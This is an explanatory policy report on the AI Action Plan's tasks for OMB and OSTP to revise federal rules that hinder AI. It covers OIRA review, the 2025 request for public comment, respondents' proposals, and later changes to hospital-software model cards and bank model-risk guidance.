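# OMB's assignments under America's AI Action Plan to remove regulatory barriers to AI

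## What did the AI Action Plan ask OMB to do, and what powers does OMB have to do it?

In July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan), which lists more than ninety steps federal agencies could take to help keep the United States ahead in artificial intelligence. The Action Plan assigns two of the steps on regulatory barriers to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets, rules and grant policy. OMB is to work with agencies to revise or repeal federal rules that hinder AI. It is also to have agencies consider a state's AI regulation when they award discretionary grants, which agencies give out by their own judgment, within statutory limits, rather than by a formula. The Action Plan gave a related task to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President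 and has no power of its own to change other agencies' rules. OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI.

### OMB and its regulatory office

OMB exerts most of its influence over regulation through a small branch, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). In *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)*, the Congressional Research Service (2025) estimated its staff at 58 full-time posts out of about 510 in OMB. Congress created OIRA in 1980 to hold down federal paperwork, and by statute an agency needs OIRA's approval before it makes the public fill in a form, keep a record or report data.

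OIRA's better-known power, reviewing agencies' draft rules, comes from presidential orders. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to send their drafts to OMB before publishing them. Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. In February 2025 Donald Trump extended it to the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, that earlier presidents had left out. A president can require this review because he supervises the agencies, but he cannot use an executive order to give OMB a decision that Congress has assigned to someone else.

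### From the January order to the July plan

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave three of his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for American "dominance" in AI, in coordination with OMB's director and others (Federal Register, 2025). OMB thus had a formal role in drafting the assignments it later received.

The January order had already set a narrower deregulatory task. It required the advisers to review everything agencies had done under Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, and required the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. It also gave OMB 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The Action Plan extended the search for obstacles to all federal rules, most of which were not written with AI in mind.

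The White House also asked the public early in 2025 what the plan should contain, and received over 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The plan appeared on July 23, a day after the 180-day deadline. OSTP made a separate request to the public in September 2025, about existing rules.

### The wording of the assignments

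The relevant section of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", is about a page long. It has a paragraph of policy followed by five recommended actions.

The first task is for OSTP, which should issue a request for information about current federal regulations that "hinder AI innovation and adoption" and then work with the relevant agencies "to take appropriate action". The plan does not specify what action would be appropriate.

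The second is OMB's review, in which OMB should lead work with all federal agencies to find, and then revise or repeal, seven kinds of document: "regulations, rules, memoranda, administrative orders, guidance documents, policy statements, and interagency agreements". The list matches, in the same order, the definition of "regulation" in Executive Order 14192, the general deregulation order that Trump had signed on January 31 and that the plan cites in the same sentence. It covers much more than binding regulations, including letters and memoranda that tell companies how an agency interprets the law. It leaves out statutes because agencies can't repeal them.

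If the definition comes from the January 31 order, the order's exceptions presumably apply too. The order excludes regulations issued for military, national security, foreign affairs or immigration functions, and those on an agency's own organization and staff. That would seem to keep many export controls on AI chips out of OMB's review, and the Action Plan elsewhere calls for tighter export controls.

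A document qualifies for revision or repeal if it would "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". The plan does not define "unnecessarily", although that word is the only test. Nearly every safety or privacy rule hinders some use of AI, so disputes over a particular rule will be about whether the hindrance is necessary, and to what end. OSTP's task does not include the word "unnecessarily", so its request could bring in many rules that OMB and the agencies later decide to keep.

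The plan also asks OMB to work with agencies that run discretionary grant programs related to AI, so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when choosing whom to fund. The agencies should give less where the state's rules on AI "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". A state law would have to threaten the purpose of the particular grant, not just irritate AI companies, although the word "may" sets a low bar for showing that. The wording doesn't confine the loss to state governments, so a university or company in the state could lose an award over a law it had no part in making.

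Because this assignment must be carried out "consistent with applicable law," an agency may weigh a state's AI rules only where the statute authorizing the grant allows it. OMB's review of federal rules has the same limit under Executive Order 14192, which agencies must also carry out consistently with applicable law.

In the opening paragraph, the White House says the federal government should not let AI-related money go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations that waste it, but should leave states free to pass "prudent" laws that are not "unduly restrictive" to innovation. A state law must apparently meet both conditions to be protected, and a federal official would judge whether it does. The instruction to OMB does not repeat the promise to leave states free to pass such laws, so an agency applying the funding test would have to take it from the opening paragraph.

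The other two actions call for the Federal Communications Commission to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its work, and for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier AI-related investigations and orders.

### Recommendations without a date

None of this is law. Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP, signed the plan with David Sacks, then the President's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. They described its contents as "policy recommendations". The law firm McDermott, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), called them "nonbinding policy goals". Another firm, Lowenstein Sandler, told its clients that the plan is "not self-executing", meaning that OMB, OSTP and the two commissions would each have to act before anything changed. Executive branch officials have every reason to treat the plan as the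 President's wish, but it is not legally binding on companies, states or courts.

Trump turned parts of the plan into formal orders on the day it came out. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists three executive orders of July 23, 2025, on AI exports, permits for data centers and "woke AI" in government. Trump issued no separate order for the general review of federal rules, and he did not issue one for the funding test until December 2025.

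The tasks for OMB and OSTP also have no deadline or reporting requirement, although Executive Order 14179 had set 60-day and 180-day deadlines and another part of the plan recommends meetings on AI evaluation "at least twice per year" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). At the launch, the trade publication MeriTalk reported that the White House spoke of acting "in the coming weeks and months". A member of the drafting team, writing in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, expected the work to take "weeks, months, and years". The plan also doesn't set a number of rules to find or require a published list for the red-tape tasks, so outsiders have no official standard for judging whether OMB has done what it was asked.

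### Executive Order 14192 and OIRA review

The Plan ties its review of federal rules to Executive Order 14192, which gives the review most of whatever force it has. In his first term, Trump required agencies to repeal two regulations for every new one (DLA Piper, 2025). The order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), raises the number to ten and adds a cap on costs. For fiscal year 2025, the new costs from all of an agency's rules, minus the savings from its repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal year 2026, OMB's director gives each agency an annual cost allowance, which can be negative. An agency may not exceed it unless a statute requires the rule or the director approves in writing. The director also controls the Unified Agenda, the government's published list of planned rules. An agency generally needs his written approval to issue a rule that isn't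 on the list.

In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, OIRA's acting administrator, Jeffrey Clark (2025), explained how to count new rules and repeals, and his definitions favor repeal. An agency must offset a new rule or guidance document with ten repeals only if it is "significant" and imposes costs. A repeal counts whether or not it is significant, as long as it is final and saves money, and withdrawing guidance or shortening a form can count. An agency can also count the formal withdrawal of a significant rule that the Biden administration proposed but never finished, though it cannot claim any savings from the withdrawal.

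So an agency that wants to issue a costly new rule has a motive to look for old ones to repeal, but those rules don't have to involve AI. An agency gets the same credit for repealing ten rules on food labels as for repealing ten that kept AI out of hospitals. To steer agencies toward repealing rules that hinder AI, OMB has to use persuasion and its role in the review process.

An agency sends OIRA each significant rule twice, first as a proposal and then in its final form. A rule is significant if it has large economic effects, clashes with another agency's action, changes the budgetary effect of grants or benefits, or raises novel legal or policy issues, as a rule about AI often will. OIRA checks the draft against the President's policies, examines the agency's analysis of costs and benefits, and circulates the draft to other interested agencies. OIRA has up to 90 days, and the agency generally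 may not publish the rule until OIRA approves it. OIRA shortened the wait for repeals on October 21, 2025, according to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*. Under OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, a review of a repeal should normally take no more than 28 days, or 14 if the agency considers the old rule unlawful on its face.

OIRA review is a strong way to stop or reshape a rule that an agency wants to issue, but a weaker way to start a repeal the agency does not want, because OIRA can only review existing drafts.

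### How a barrier becomes a repeal

Suppose an agency's regulation requires a certified technician to examine every scan of a pipeline weld. A pipeline company wants an AI system to do the first reading, and complains to OSTP or OMB. Neither office can repeal the regulation. OMB can take the complaint to the agency, have a repeal added to the Unified Agenda, and point out the credit the agency would earn for it. The agency still decides, because Congress gave it the authority to make the rule and Executive Order 14192 expressly preserves that authority.

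The agency's lawyers then read the statute. If Congress required the technician by law, the agency can't drop the requirement unless Congress amends the statute. If Congress only told the agency to make sure that welds are safe, the agency can change the method, but it must still make sure they are safe.

The agency then begins notice and comment. It drafts a proposal, sends it to OIRA if it is significant, and publishes it for comment. The company, the technicians and people living along the pipeline may all respond. After considering the comments, the agency settles on a final text, goes back to OIRA and publishes the final rule with its reasons. Because the repeal lifts a restriction, it can take effect without the usual 30-day wait. The repeal counts toward the ten only once it is final.

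An opponent can now sue. Judges apply the same "arbitrary and capricious" test to a repeal as to a new rule, as OIRA's October memorandum acknowledges, so the agency must show that it considered the evidence and had good reasons for the change. If the record contains nothing on how often AI systems miss a cracked weld, the court may well set the repeal aside, which normally brings the old regulation back.

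The October memorandum also encourages agencies to repeal some regulations without notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip that procedure for "good cause", and OIRA argues that good cause exists whenever a regulation is plainly unlawful, because no comment could make it lawful. Under the memorandum, an agency need not wait for a court ruling if it finds the regulation unlawful under one of ten Supreme Court decisions that Trump listed in April 2025 and has a "reasonably good chance" of winning in court. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, took this as a sign that OMB is undeterred by the lawsuits likely to follow. The exception is probably less useful for AI than it sounds, because a rule can predate AI and fit it badly without being unlawful. The pipeline regulation would still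 have to go through notice and comment unless the agency concluded that Congress had never authorized it.

Suppose the same agency once sent pipeline companies a letter saying that any use of AI in inspections would be grounds for an extra audit. The agency can usually withdraw guidance like this with a short notice, and the process could finish within weeks. OIRA may want to review the withdrawal first if the letter was significant. The agency doesn't have to go through notice and comment unless a statute or its own regulations require it. Lawsuits are also less likely, though a court might step in if the letter had worked in practice as a binding rule.

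But the company gains less from the letter's withdrawal, because the agency can still audit, the technician regulation still stands, and a later administration can reissue the letter just as quickly. OMB can expect its fastest results from changes to guidance, but those changes are also the easiest to undo.

### First reactions

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), posted the day after the launch, praises the review's "open-ended approach". It argues that the biggest barriers to AI are mostly older rules for fields such as health care, finance and education, rather than rules about AI. Those rules built up over decades and codify the best practice of an earlier time. If that is right, OMB is a sensible choice to lead the review, because no single agency sees all those rules, but the job is very large for an office of 58. The foundation also considered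 the funding test a "reasonable incentive" against a patchwork of state laws.

Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025), writing for the consumer group Public Citizen in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*, called the funding test "Moratorium lite", a few weeks after the Senate had removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. They objected that "burdensome" and "unduly restrictive" are undefined, so states are subject to the judgment of whoever applies them. Both terms come from the opening paragraph. The instruction to OMB has a somewhat tighter test, but that test is undefined too, so the objection holds. The paper says almost nothing specific about OMB's review of federal rules, though it warns in general terms that quick deregulation invites lawsuits and reversals under the next president.

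In *The AI Action Plan*, the center-right American Action Forum welcomed the plan's deregulatory aim but thought its steps would be "unenforceable without congressional action". That goes too far for federal rules, because an agency doesn't need Congress's approval to repeal a regulation it had the discretion to write. But it is a fair point about barriers that Congress itself put into statute. The forum also raised a constitutional limit on the use of federal funding to pressure states. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funds to make them expand the program.

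## What did OSTP ask the public, and what did the respondents answer?

OSTP published its request for information on September 26, 2025, two months after the Action Plan, and gave the public until October 27 to reply. The *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (OSTP, 2025) asked which federal statutes, regulations, guidance, forms and administrative processes "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The Action Plan had mentioned only regulations, so OSTP's addition of statutes invited complaints about barriers that only Congress can remove. OSTP also added the word "unnecessarily" to its assignment.

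### Five kinds of barrier

OSTP started from the view that most federal rules predate modern AI and assume that a human does the work. These rules assume, for example, that a person made each decision and can explain it, that someone supervises the operation, and that a product stays the same after a regulator tests it. A medical device regulation may allow for occasional updates, but an AI diagnostic tool may change continuously.

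OSTP sorted the resulting barriers into five categories:

| Category | OSTP's example or description | OSTP's suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | Mandatory human supervision or documentation that does not fit how AI works | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programs, conditional approvals, temporary experimental authority |
| Structural incompatibility | A statute that requires a human decision-maker or prohibits automated data practices | New legislation or a comprehensive revision of the regulations |
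| Lack of regulatory clarity | Laws that plausibly cover AI, with too little guidance on how to comply | Guidance, interpretive rules, standards for particular sectors, clearer enforcement priorities |
| Direct hindrance | Guidance that stops federal workers from using AI on their work computers | None specified |
| Organizational factors | Agencies that do not know they can already make exceptions | None specified |

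The main difference between a mismatch and a structural incompatibility is that an agency has the legal power to relax the rule causing a mismatch, whereas a structural incompatibility requires rewriting the rule or the statute. OSTP called rules aimed directly at AI a "major hindrance", but its only example was about the government's own employees.

OSTP then put six questions to the public. It asked which uses of AI were hindered by federal rules, and which rules were responsible, requesting legal citations. It asked which waivers and similar tools agencies were neglecting, and how to change incompatible rules "while preserving regulatory objectives". It also asked what kind of clarification would help and which organizational factors created barriers.

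OSTP's tone was more cautious than the Action Plan's. It wrote that the country could not realize AI's benefits through "complete de-regulation", and that suitable rules build the public trust that adoption depends on. It wanted to hear about troublesome rules even where their "core policy objectives remain valid". It told respondents it would not answer individual submissions or treat a reply as a commitment to act.

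### How many replied

The Federal Register page for the request shows 793 comments in docket OSTP-TECH-2025-0067. The docket held only 243 shortly before the deadline, so most of the comments probably arrived at the end. The request that preceded the Action Plan drew 10,068 responses, which NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, published in *Comments Received in Response to*.

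The gap probably has more to do with the questions than with public interest. Anyone with an opinion on AI could answer the earlier request, which asked what the government's priorities should be, while the 2025 request was aimed at people who could cite the Code of Federal Regulations. Trade associations, think tanks and advocacy groups sent detailed letters, and the Partnership for Public Service (2025), a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, submitted comments on October 24. Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* described the exercise as a twist on traditional lobbying, in which industry could tell the government what not to regulate.

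### Rules that assume a driver

Transportation fits OSTP's theory best. When a commercial truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, federal regulations require warning devices, such as triangles, in three places along the road within ten minutes. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to put them out. TechNet (2025), a trade association of technology executives, cited this requirement and the limits on drivers' working hours (49 CFR Part 395), which exist to prevent fatigue. In 2023, Aurora and Waymo, two developers of self-driving vehicles, had asked regulators to accept warning beacons on the cab in place of the roadside devices. By the time TechNet wrote, some operators of driverless trucks had a temporary waiver to use the beacons.

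*Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025), from a market-oriented research group, gives similar examples. Aviation regulations (14 CFR Part 61) require a pilot to carry a certificate and hold a medical certificate. Federal vehicle standard 135 requires a car's brakes to have a foot control.

Respondents also had evidence on waivers, the remedy OSTP seemed to prefer. General Motors applied in January 2018 for an exemption for a self-driving car. Regulators spent 15 months on the application before asking for public comment, and the company withdrew it in 2020 without a decision. The R Street Institute (2025), a center-right think tank, pointed out that even a successful applicant may use the exemption for only 2,500 vehicles a year (49 U.S.C. § 30113). It wanted Congress to raise the cap to at least 100,000 and require regulators to decide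 within six months. A rule can therefore look like a mismatch while a company is testing a few cars but become a structural barrier once the company wants to sell many.

Fruits and colleagues wanted agencies to hold off on detailed AI rules until they had evidence from real use. They cited as precedent a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, under which the aviation regulator licensed launches but could not write most safety rules for the people on board until 2023. This precedent only partly applies to AI, which can endanger people who have not consented to the risk, such as motorists who share a road with a driverless truck. Under the 2004 law, space passengers had to give informed consent in writing, and the regulator could still protect everyone else.

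### Hospitals, banks and government computers

Fruits and colleagues also objected to the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medical devices (21 CFR Part 814), which assumes a fixed design. If a tumor-detecting program improves as it reads more scans, each improvement could need a new review. The agency already lets manufacturers describe planned changes in advance. Fruits and colleagues would go further and have the agency approve the manufacturer's system for testing and monitoring updates.

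In *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025), the American Hospital Association complained about 42 CFR Part 2, which makes providers keep records of addiction treatment separate from a patient's other records. The association wanted Congress to bring those records fully under HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy.

The association supports deregulation, but it also wanted stricter rules for other companies. It argued that AI vendors that handle patient data outside HIPAA should meet comparable standards, and that a trained clinician should review every recommendation by an insurer's software to deny care. Hospitals have a financial stake in those denials, because by the association's figures insurers eventually pay 70 percent of the claims they first deny. The clinician review is a human-oversight requirement of the kind OSTP had listed among its examples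 of outdated assumptions.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had the longest list of requests. The Chamber objected to the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guidance, arguing that it makes banks document a low-risk AI tool as thoroughly as a high-risk one. It wanted regulators to let AI decide, under careful controls, when a bank should file a report of suspicious activity. It also wanted faster security approval for AI in government cloud services through the FedRAMP program. R Street also complained that approval was slow, noting that it takes 6 to 18 months while developers may retrain a model every week.

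Some of the Chamber's requests had little to do with AI. One was for permission to distribute medication guides electronically instead of on paper, which may be sensible but would do little to speed up the adoption of AI. The Chamber also asked for a narrow exemption from the criminal laws on child sexual abuse material, which would help safety work by letting testers legally check whether a model produces such material.

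R Street described copyright as perhaps the biggest impediment to AI, citing more than 50 lawsuits against AI companies. It wanted courts to treat training models on copyrighted works as fair use, which needs no license. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, asked the administration to promote licensing agreements instead, Axios reported. Judges will decide most of this dispute, and OMB's review of agency rules can do little about it.

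### Guidance left over from the Biden administration

In *Comment for the Record*, Hedger (2025) wrote on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, and focused on nonbinding documents. He wanted the administration to rescind the voluntary AI safety commitments companies had made under Biden and a set of Labor Department principles on AI and workers that the department had already taken off its website. He argued that even dormant policies create uncertainty, because states may copy them and a later president may revive them.

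His case is stronger for the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Colorado's AI law gives companies that follow the framework a defense against enforcement, so a voluntary federal guide can have legal effects through state law. Hedger and the Chamber wanted NIST to revise the framework. TechNet saw more use for it and suggested that agencies accept compliance with an updated version as evidence that a company had taken due care.

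TechNet also asked OSTP to work with OMB and its regulatory office to set up a formal process for finding rules written for human-operated systems. Fruits and colleagues asked for a systematic audit. Both requests overlap heavily with the job the Action Plan had given OMB three months earlier, which suggests that OMB's review was not yet very visible to outsiders.

### One rule in detail: reasons for refusing credit

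The Chamber, TechNet and the International Center for Law & Economics all cited the same lending rule. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B (12 CFR Part 1002), a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised in Circular 2022-03 that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons.

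Suppose a bank scores applicants with a simple points system. If a woman loses most of her points for a short credit history and high debts, the bank gives her those reasons. The bank then switches to a neural network that combines hundreds of inputs and produces only her estimated chance of default. The network may predict defaults better, but nobody can tell from it what reasons to give her.

Fruits and colleagues say the bank can give up the network, construct an explanation after the decision, or invest in software that estimates which inputs mattered. But two such programs can give different answers, and the bank may not know which one is accurate.

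Fruits and colleagues classed the rule as a regulatory mismatch, for which OSTP suggested a waiver or similar remedy. The Chamber proposed a "safe harbor" for lenders that use modern AI under internal controls, an approach it thought could still meet the law's transparency requirements. TechNet wanted regulators to issue joint guidance on which explanations are good enough, which OSTP had listed as a remedy for lack of clarity. If no explanation of a neural network can be accurate enough, the barrier is structural, because the statute itself requires lenders to give reasons. The right category therefore depends on how faithfully software can explain a model's decision.

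The rule's defenders included the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), which sent OSTP a joint letter with more than thirty other organizations. NFHA (2025) and its co-signers compared the duty to explain a lending decision with the duty to label food. They thought lenders could comply by measuring the importance of each input, or by identifying what changes would have led to approval.

Fruits and colleagues anticipated this sort of defense and argued that explanations do not directly serve the law's goal, which they took to be similar approval rates for similarly qualified people in different groups. That view is too narrow, because the woman in the example might learn from the bank's reason that it has the wrong figure for her debts, or what to change before she applies again.

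The Chamber wanted discrimination claims about AI to require proof of intent, not just of disparate impact, which means that a policy produces worse results for a protected group. NFHA and its co-signers objected that intent is often impossible to find in an opaque system. If Congress or the courts required proof of intent and regulators also relaxed the duty to explain, a rejected applicant would have to prove intent with less information about the decision.

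### Are safeguards barriers?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) rejected OSTP's premise and called on it to withdraw the request. EPIC complained that OSTP had asked only which laws hinder AI, not which new laws people need. Public Citizen (2025) called it "misleading" to claim that federal rules are holding AI back. It wanted to keep civil rights, consumer, labor and environmental law intact, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached record valuations under the existing rules. Those valuations are good evidence that regulation has not stopped companies from building AI. But most of the cited rules concern using AI, and the valuations are weaker evidence about whether regulation stops a bank or a trucking company from doing that.

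EPIC quoted OSTP's statement that suitable policies enable innovation "while safeguarding the public interest". In two of its six questions, OSTP asked about modifying rules without giving up their objectives and about clarifying them, which partly answers the criticism that it asked only about removing rules. But it didn't ask what harm a rule prevents or what might go wrong under a waiver, and a company could answer all six questions fully without mentioning either.

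OSTP's assurance about objectives is convincing where a rule's purpose is separate from its method. For example, roadside triangles exist to warn traffic, and a beacon may do that just as well. The assurance is harder to apply to explanation, accountability and human oversight, which OSTP treated as assumptions about how people work. The civil rights groups described civil rights law as "the legal infrastructure that makes responsible AI possible". They saw all three as things the law is meant to secure, so in their view dropping explanation would mean dropping part of the law's objective.

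They also cited OMB's 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, which requires human oversight and other safeguards for high-stakes systems. Michael Akinwumi, NFHA's chief AI officer, said in a press release that OSTP was describing as burdens the same principles OMB relies on. This is a fair objection to treating oversight in general as a barrier, but it does not settle whether a specific requirement, such as having a driver in a truck, is necessary.

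The joint letter also asked for new obligations, including independent audits of AI systems in areas such as housing, lending and hiring. It urged OSTP to have agencies restore guidance they had withdrawn on housing advertisements and hiring software. Axios attributed very similar views on civil rights law and audits to the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group.

Respondents agreed on more here than their rhetoric suggests. NetChoice, TechNet and the International Center for Law & Economics all argued that Congress needs to pass few new AI laws because existing ones already prohibit discrimination and fraud. Fruits and colleagues cited a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, whose recruiting software had allegedly rejected older applicants automatically. They wanted clearer guidance on how companies should test for discrimination, which is close to what the civil rights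 groups wanted. But the argument against new laws holds only as long as agencies enforce the existing ones, and it is much weaker if claimants must first prove intent.

### Answers about state laws

None of OSTP's six questions was about state law, but six organizations called for a national approach to AI in place of differing state rules: the Chamber, TechNet, NetChoice, the International Center for Law & Economics, Americans for Prosperity and Alliance for the Future. The American Hospital Association and R Street made narrower requests. These eight are prominent industry and free-market groups and may not be typical of the 793.

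The Chamber discussed state laws before any federal rule. Alliance for the Future listed "One National Framework" first among its six priorities. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, named no federal regulation for repeal and asked for a temporary moratorium on new AI regulations. TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about the development of the most advanced models, but would leave states some room to deal with high-risk consumer uses.

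The most precise proposal came from Fruits and colleagues, who wanted Congress to bar states from regulating how companies design, develop, train and validate AI models, much as it barred them in 1978 from regulating airline prices and routes. States could still enforce general laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products. Hedger suggested revising the NIST framework, which the executive branch could do alone, so that state laws referring to it would become more consistent with federal policy.

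The hospital association wanted Congress to let HIPAA override state health privacy laws. R Street wanted the federal energy regulator to override state and local policies that single out AI data centers. Axios named R Street among the groups pushing for preemption, but R Street did not ask for general preemption of state AI laws.

Several of these groups supported their case with the number of AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, which they put at more than 1,000 or 1,100. Companies have to comply only with the bills that pass. Fruits and colleagues gave better evidence with the case of a firm that sells hiring software in New York City, Colorado and California, and must follow three sets of definitions, record-keeping rules and disclosure requirements.

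Most of these groups wanted general preemption, which OSTP and OMB cannot grant because it would take an act of Congress. Public Citizen instead asked for federal standards that set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

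## Which federal rules have changed since, and how much of that is due to the plan?

Since July 2025, federal agencies have loosened at least two sets of requirements that affect AI, one for hospital software and one for banks. There is no public evidence that OMB's review under the Action Plan led to either change, although the health department gave AI policy as one of its reasons.

### What OMB and OSTP have published

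A brief search turned up no list of barriers from OMB or OSTP, no report on the comments, and no instructions to agencies on how to carry out the AI review. Such documents may exist, because White House offices often deal with agencies in private. Without them, outsiders have to rely on each agency's explanation of why it changed a rule.

OSTP's director gave a House science subcommittee a progress report in January 2026. His written statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), put the 2025 request first among the administration's steps on innovation. He wrote that his office was working with industry and the public "to relieve innovators of undue regulatory burdens", but he did not name any regulation that had changed as a result or soon would.

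When members questioned him, he was a little more specific, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, saying that the federal energy regulator now lets data centers generate their own power on site, which he claimed had been illegal under Biden. But that change concerns the power supply for AI, which the Action Plan covers under infrastructure, not under the red-tape assignments.

Representative David Rouzer asked Kratsios to name the main hurdle to innovation, and suggested that it might be the lack of a federal law overriding state ones. Kratsios agreed that this was "up there" and then argued for regulating AI sector by sector, with the Food and Drug Administration still in charge of AI diagnostics and the aviation regulator of drones. The only law he criticized by name in that answer was the European Union's AI Act. If each sector keeps its own regulator, OMB has to pursue its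 review one agency at a time.

Kratsios also said that OSTP uses an interagency council to bring agencies together when their responsibilities overlap. For example, a farmer who wants to fly a drone may have to deal with the aviation, homeland security and agriculture departments. This is useful work on what the 2025 request called organizational factors, but it happens in meetings and may produce no public documents.

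He was also asked about the AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary federal guide that NetChoice and the Chamber of Commerce wanted revised. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that covered the hearing, reported that he thought NIST, which publishes the framework, should be "depoliticized". He spoke of the revision as something he hoped to achieve, so it was probably unfinished.

In July 2026 OSTP released a report on American science that called for fewer regulatory barriers. The news agency ANI's summary, *White House Science Report* (2026), covers this appeal along with proposals on research funding and education, but does not include any specific rule among its main points.

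### Faster review for every repeal

OMB's most concrete step on deregulation after the Action Plan was its memorandum of October 21, 2025, which cut OIRA's review of a repeal from up to 90 days to 28 or 14. The memorandum took effect as an instruction to agencies, without notice and comment. It also creates a presumption that repeals are exempt from some of the consultation and analysis that other executive orders require, including consultation with Native American tribes, as Beveridge & Diamond noted.

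OMB would very likely have issued the memorandum without the Action Plan. Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation* traces it to Executive Order 14192, a second deregulation order, and an April 2025 presidential memorandum on unlawful rules. All three came before the Action Plan and apply to federal regulation in general. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) quotes Clark, OIRA's acting administrator, who gave an equally general reason when he complained of the "ossification of the regulatory process".

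It can still help an agency repeal a rule on AI, but the time saved is modest. It shortens each OIRA review by at most about two and a half months, while the health department took ten months to get from its proposal on hospital software to a final rule.

### Labels for AI in hospital software

That final rule is the clearest case of a federal agency removing a requirement written for AI. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies the software hospitals use to keep patient records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs.

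Many of these systems include predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about any such tool they supply, in what ONC calls a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known risks are. Developers also had to manage those risks.

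ONC proposed dropping both duties in December 2025 and issued the final rule on October 26, 2026. The duties end on December 28, so developers still had to comply in early December.

The original proposal would have eliminated 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule removes 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, wrote that ONC had "significantly scaled back its approach". ONC still removed the AI duties, although a large majority of the public comments on them opposed the change. It evidently cared more about this part of the proposal than about many of the others.

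ONC argued that clinicians rarely open the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discourages investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Some commenters replied that the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who decide whether to buy a tool and later check whether it works as promised.

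The commenters have the stronger argument. A hospital can still demand the same facts in its contract, but a small hospital may have little bargaining power over a large software company. Nonalgorithmic also points out that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which weakens ONC's claim that the FDA oversees their safety.

Nonalgorithmic's other evidence, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, is less direct. In Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the figure to 84 percent. This is a strong argument for checking an AI system's results but a weaker one for model cards, because Medicare learned of the problem from records of actual decisions, not from a developer's description of its product.

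AI policy was an explicit motive for the change, but the Action Plan may not have been the source. When HHS announced the proposal, it said it was carrying out Executive Order 14192 and the President's "mandate" to keep the United States ahead in AI. The law firm Reed Smith, in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, reported that HHS also cited the White House's deregulatory position on AI. The mandate could refer to Trump's January 2025 order on AI as easily as to the plan that followed it.

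ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), cites Executive Order 14192 and an April 2025 order on rules that limit competition in its statement of purpose. Both orders predate the plan. The proposed rule came out two months after comments on the 2025 request closed. That timing is consistent with some influence from the plan or the request, but equally consistent with the department already needing repeals to meet its ten-for-one target.

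### Model checks at banks

On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank will lose money or break the law by relying on a faulty calculation. The Chamber of Commerce had complained about the old guidance in its answer to the 2025 request. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version will matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

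Under the new guidance, banks should match their checks to the risk a model poses. It also states that supervisors won't criticize banks for failing to follow it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The 2011 document was also guidance, but banks and their suppliers had relied on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The regulators withdrew several related documents at the same time, including a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The withdrawals do not change the separate duty to give rejected borrowers specific reasons. The bank in the earlier example, which could not say why its neural network had turned a woman down, must still explain the decision to her, though it may now have an easier time with its examiners.

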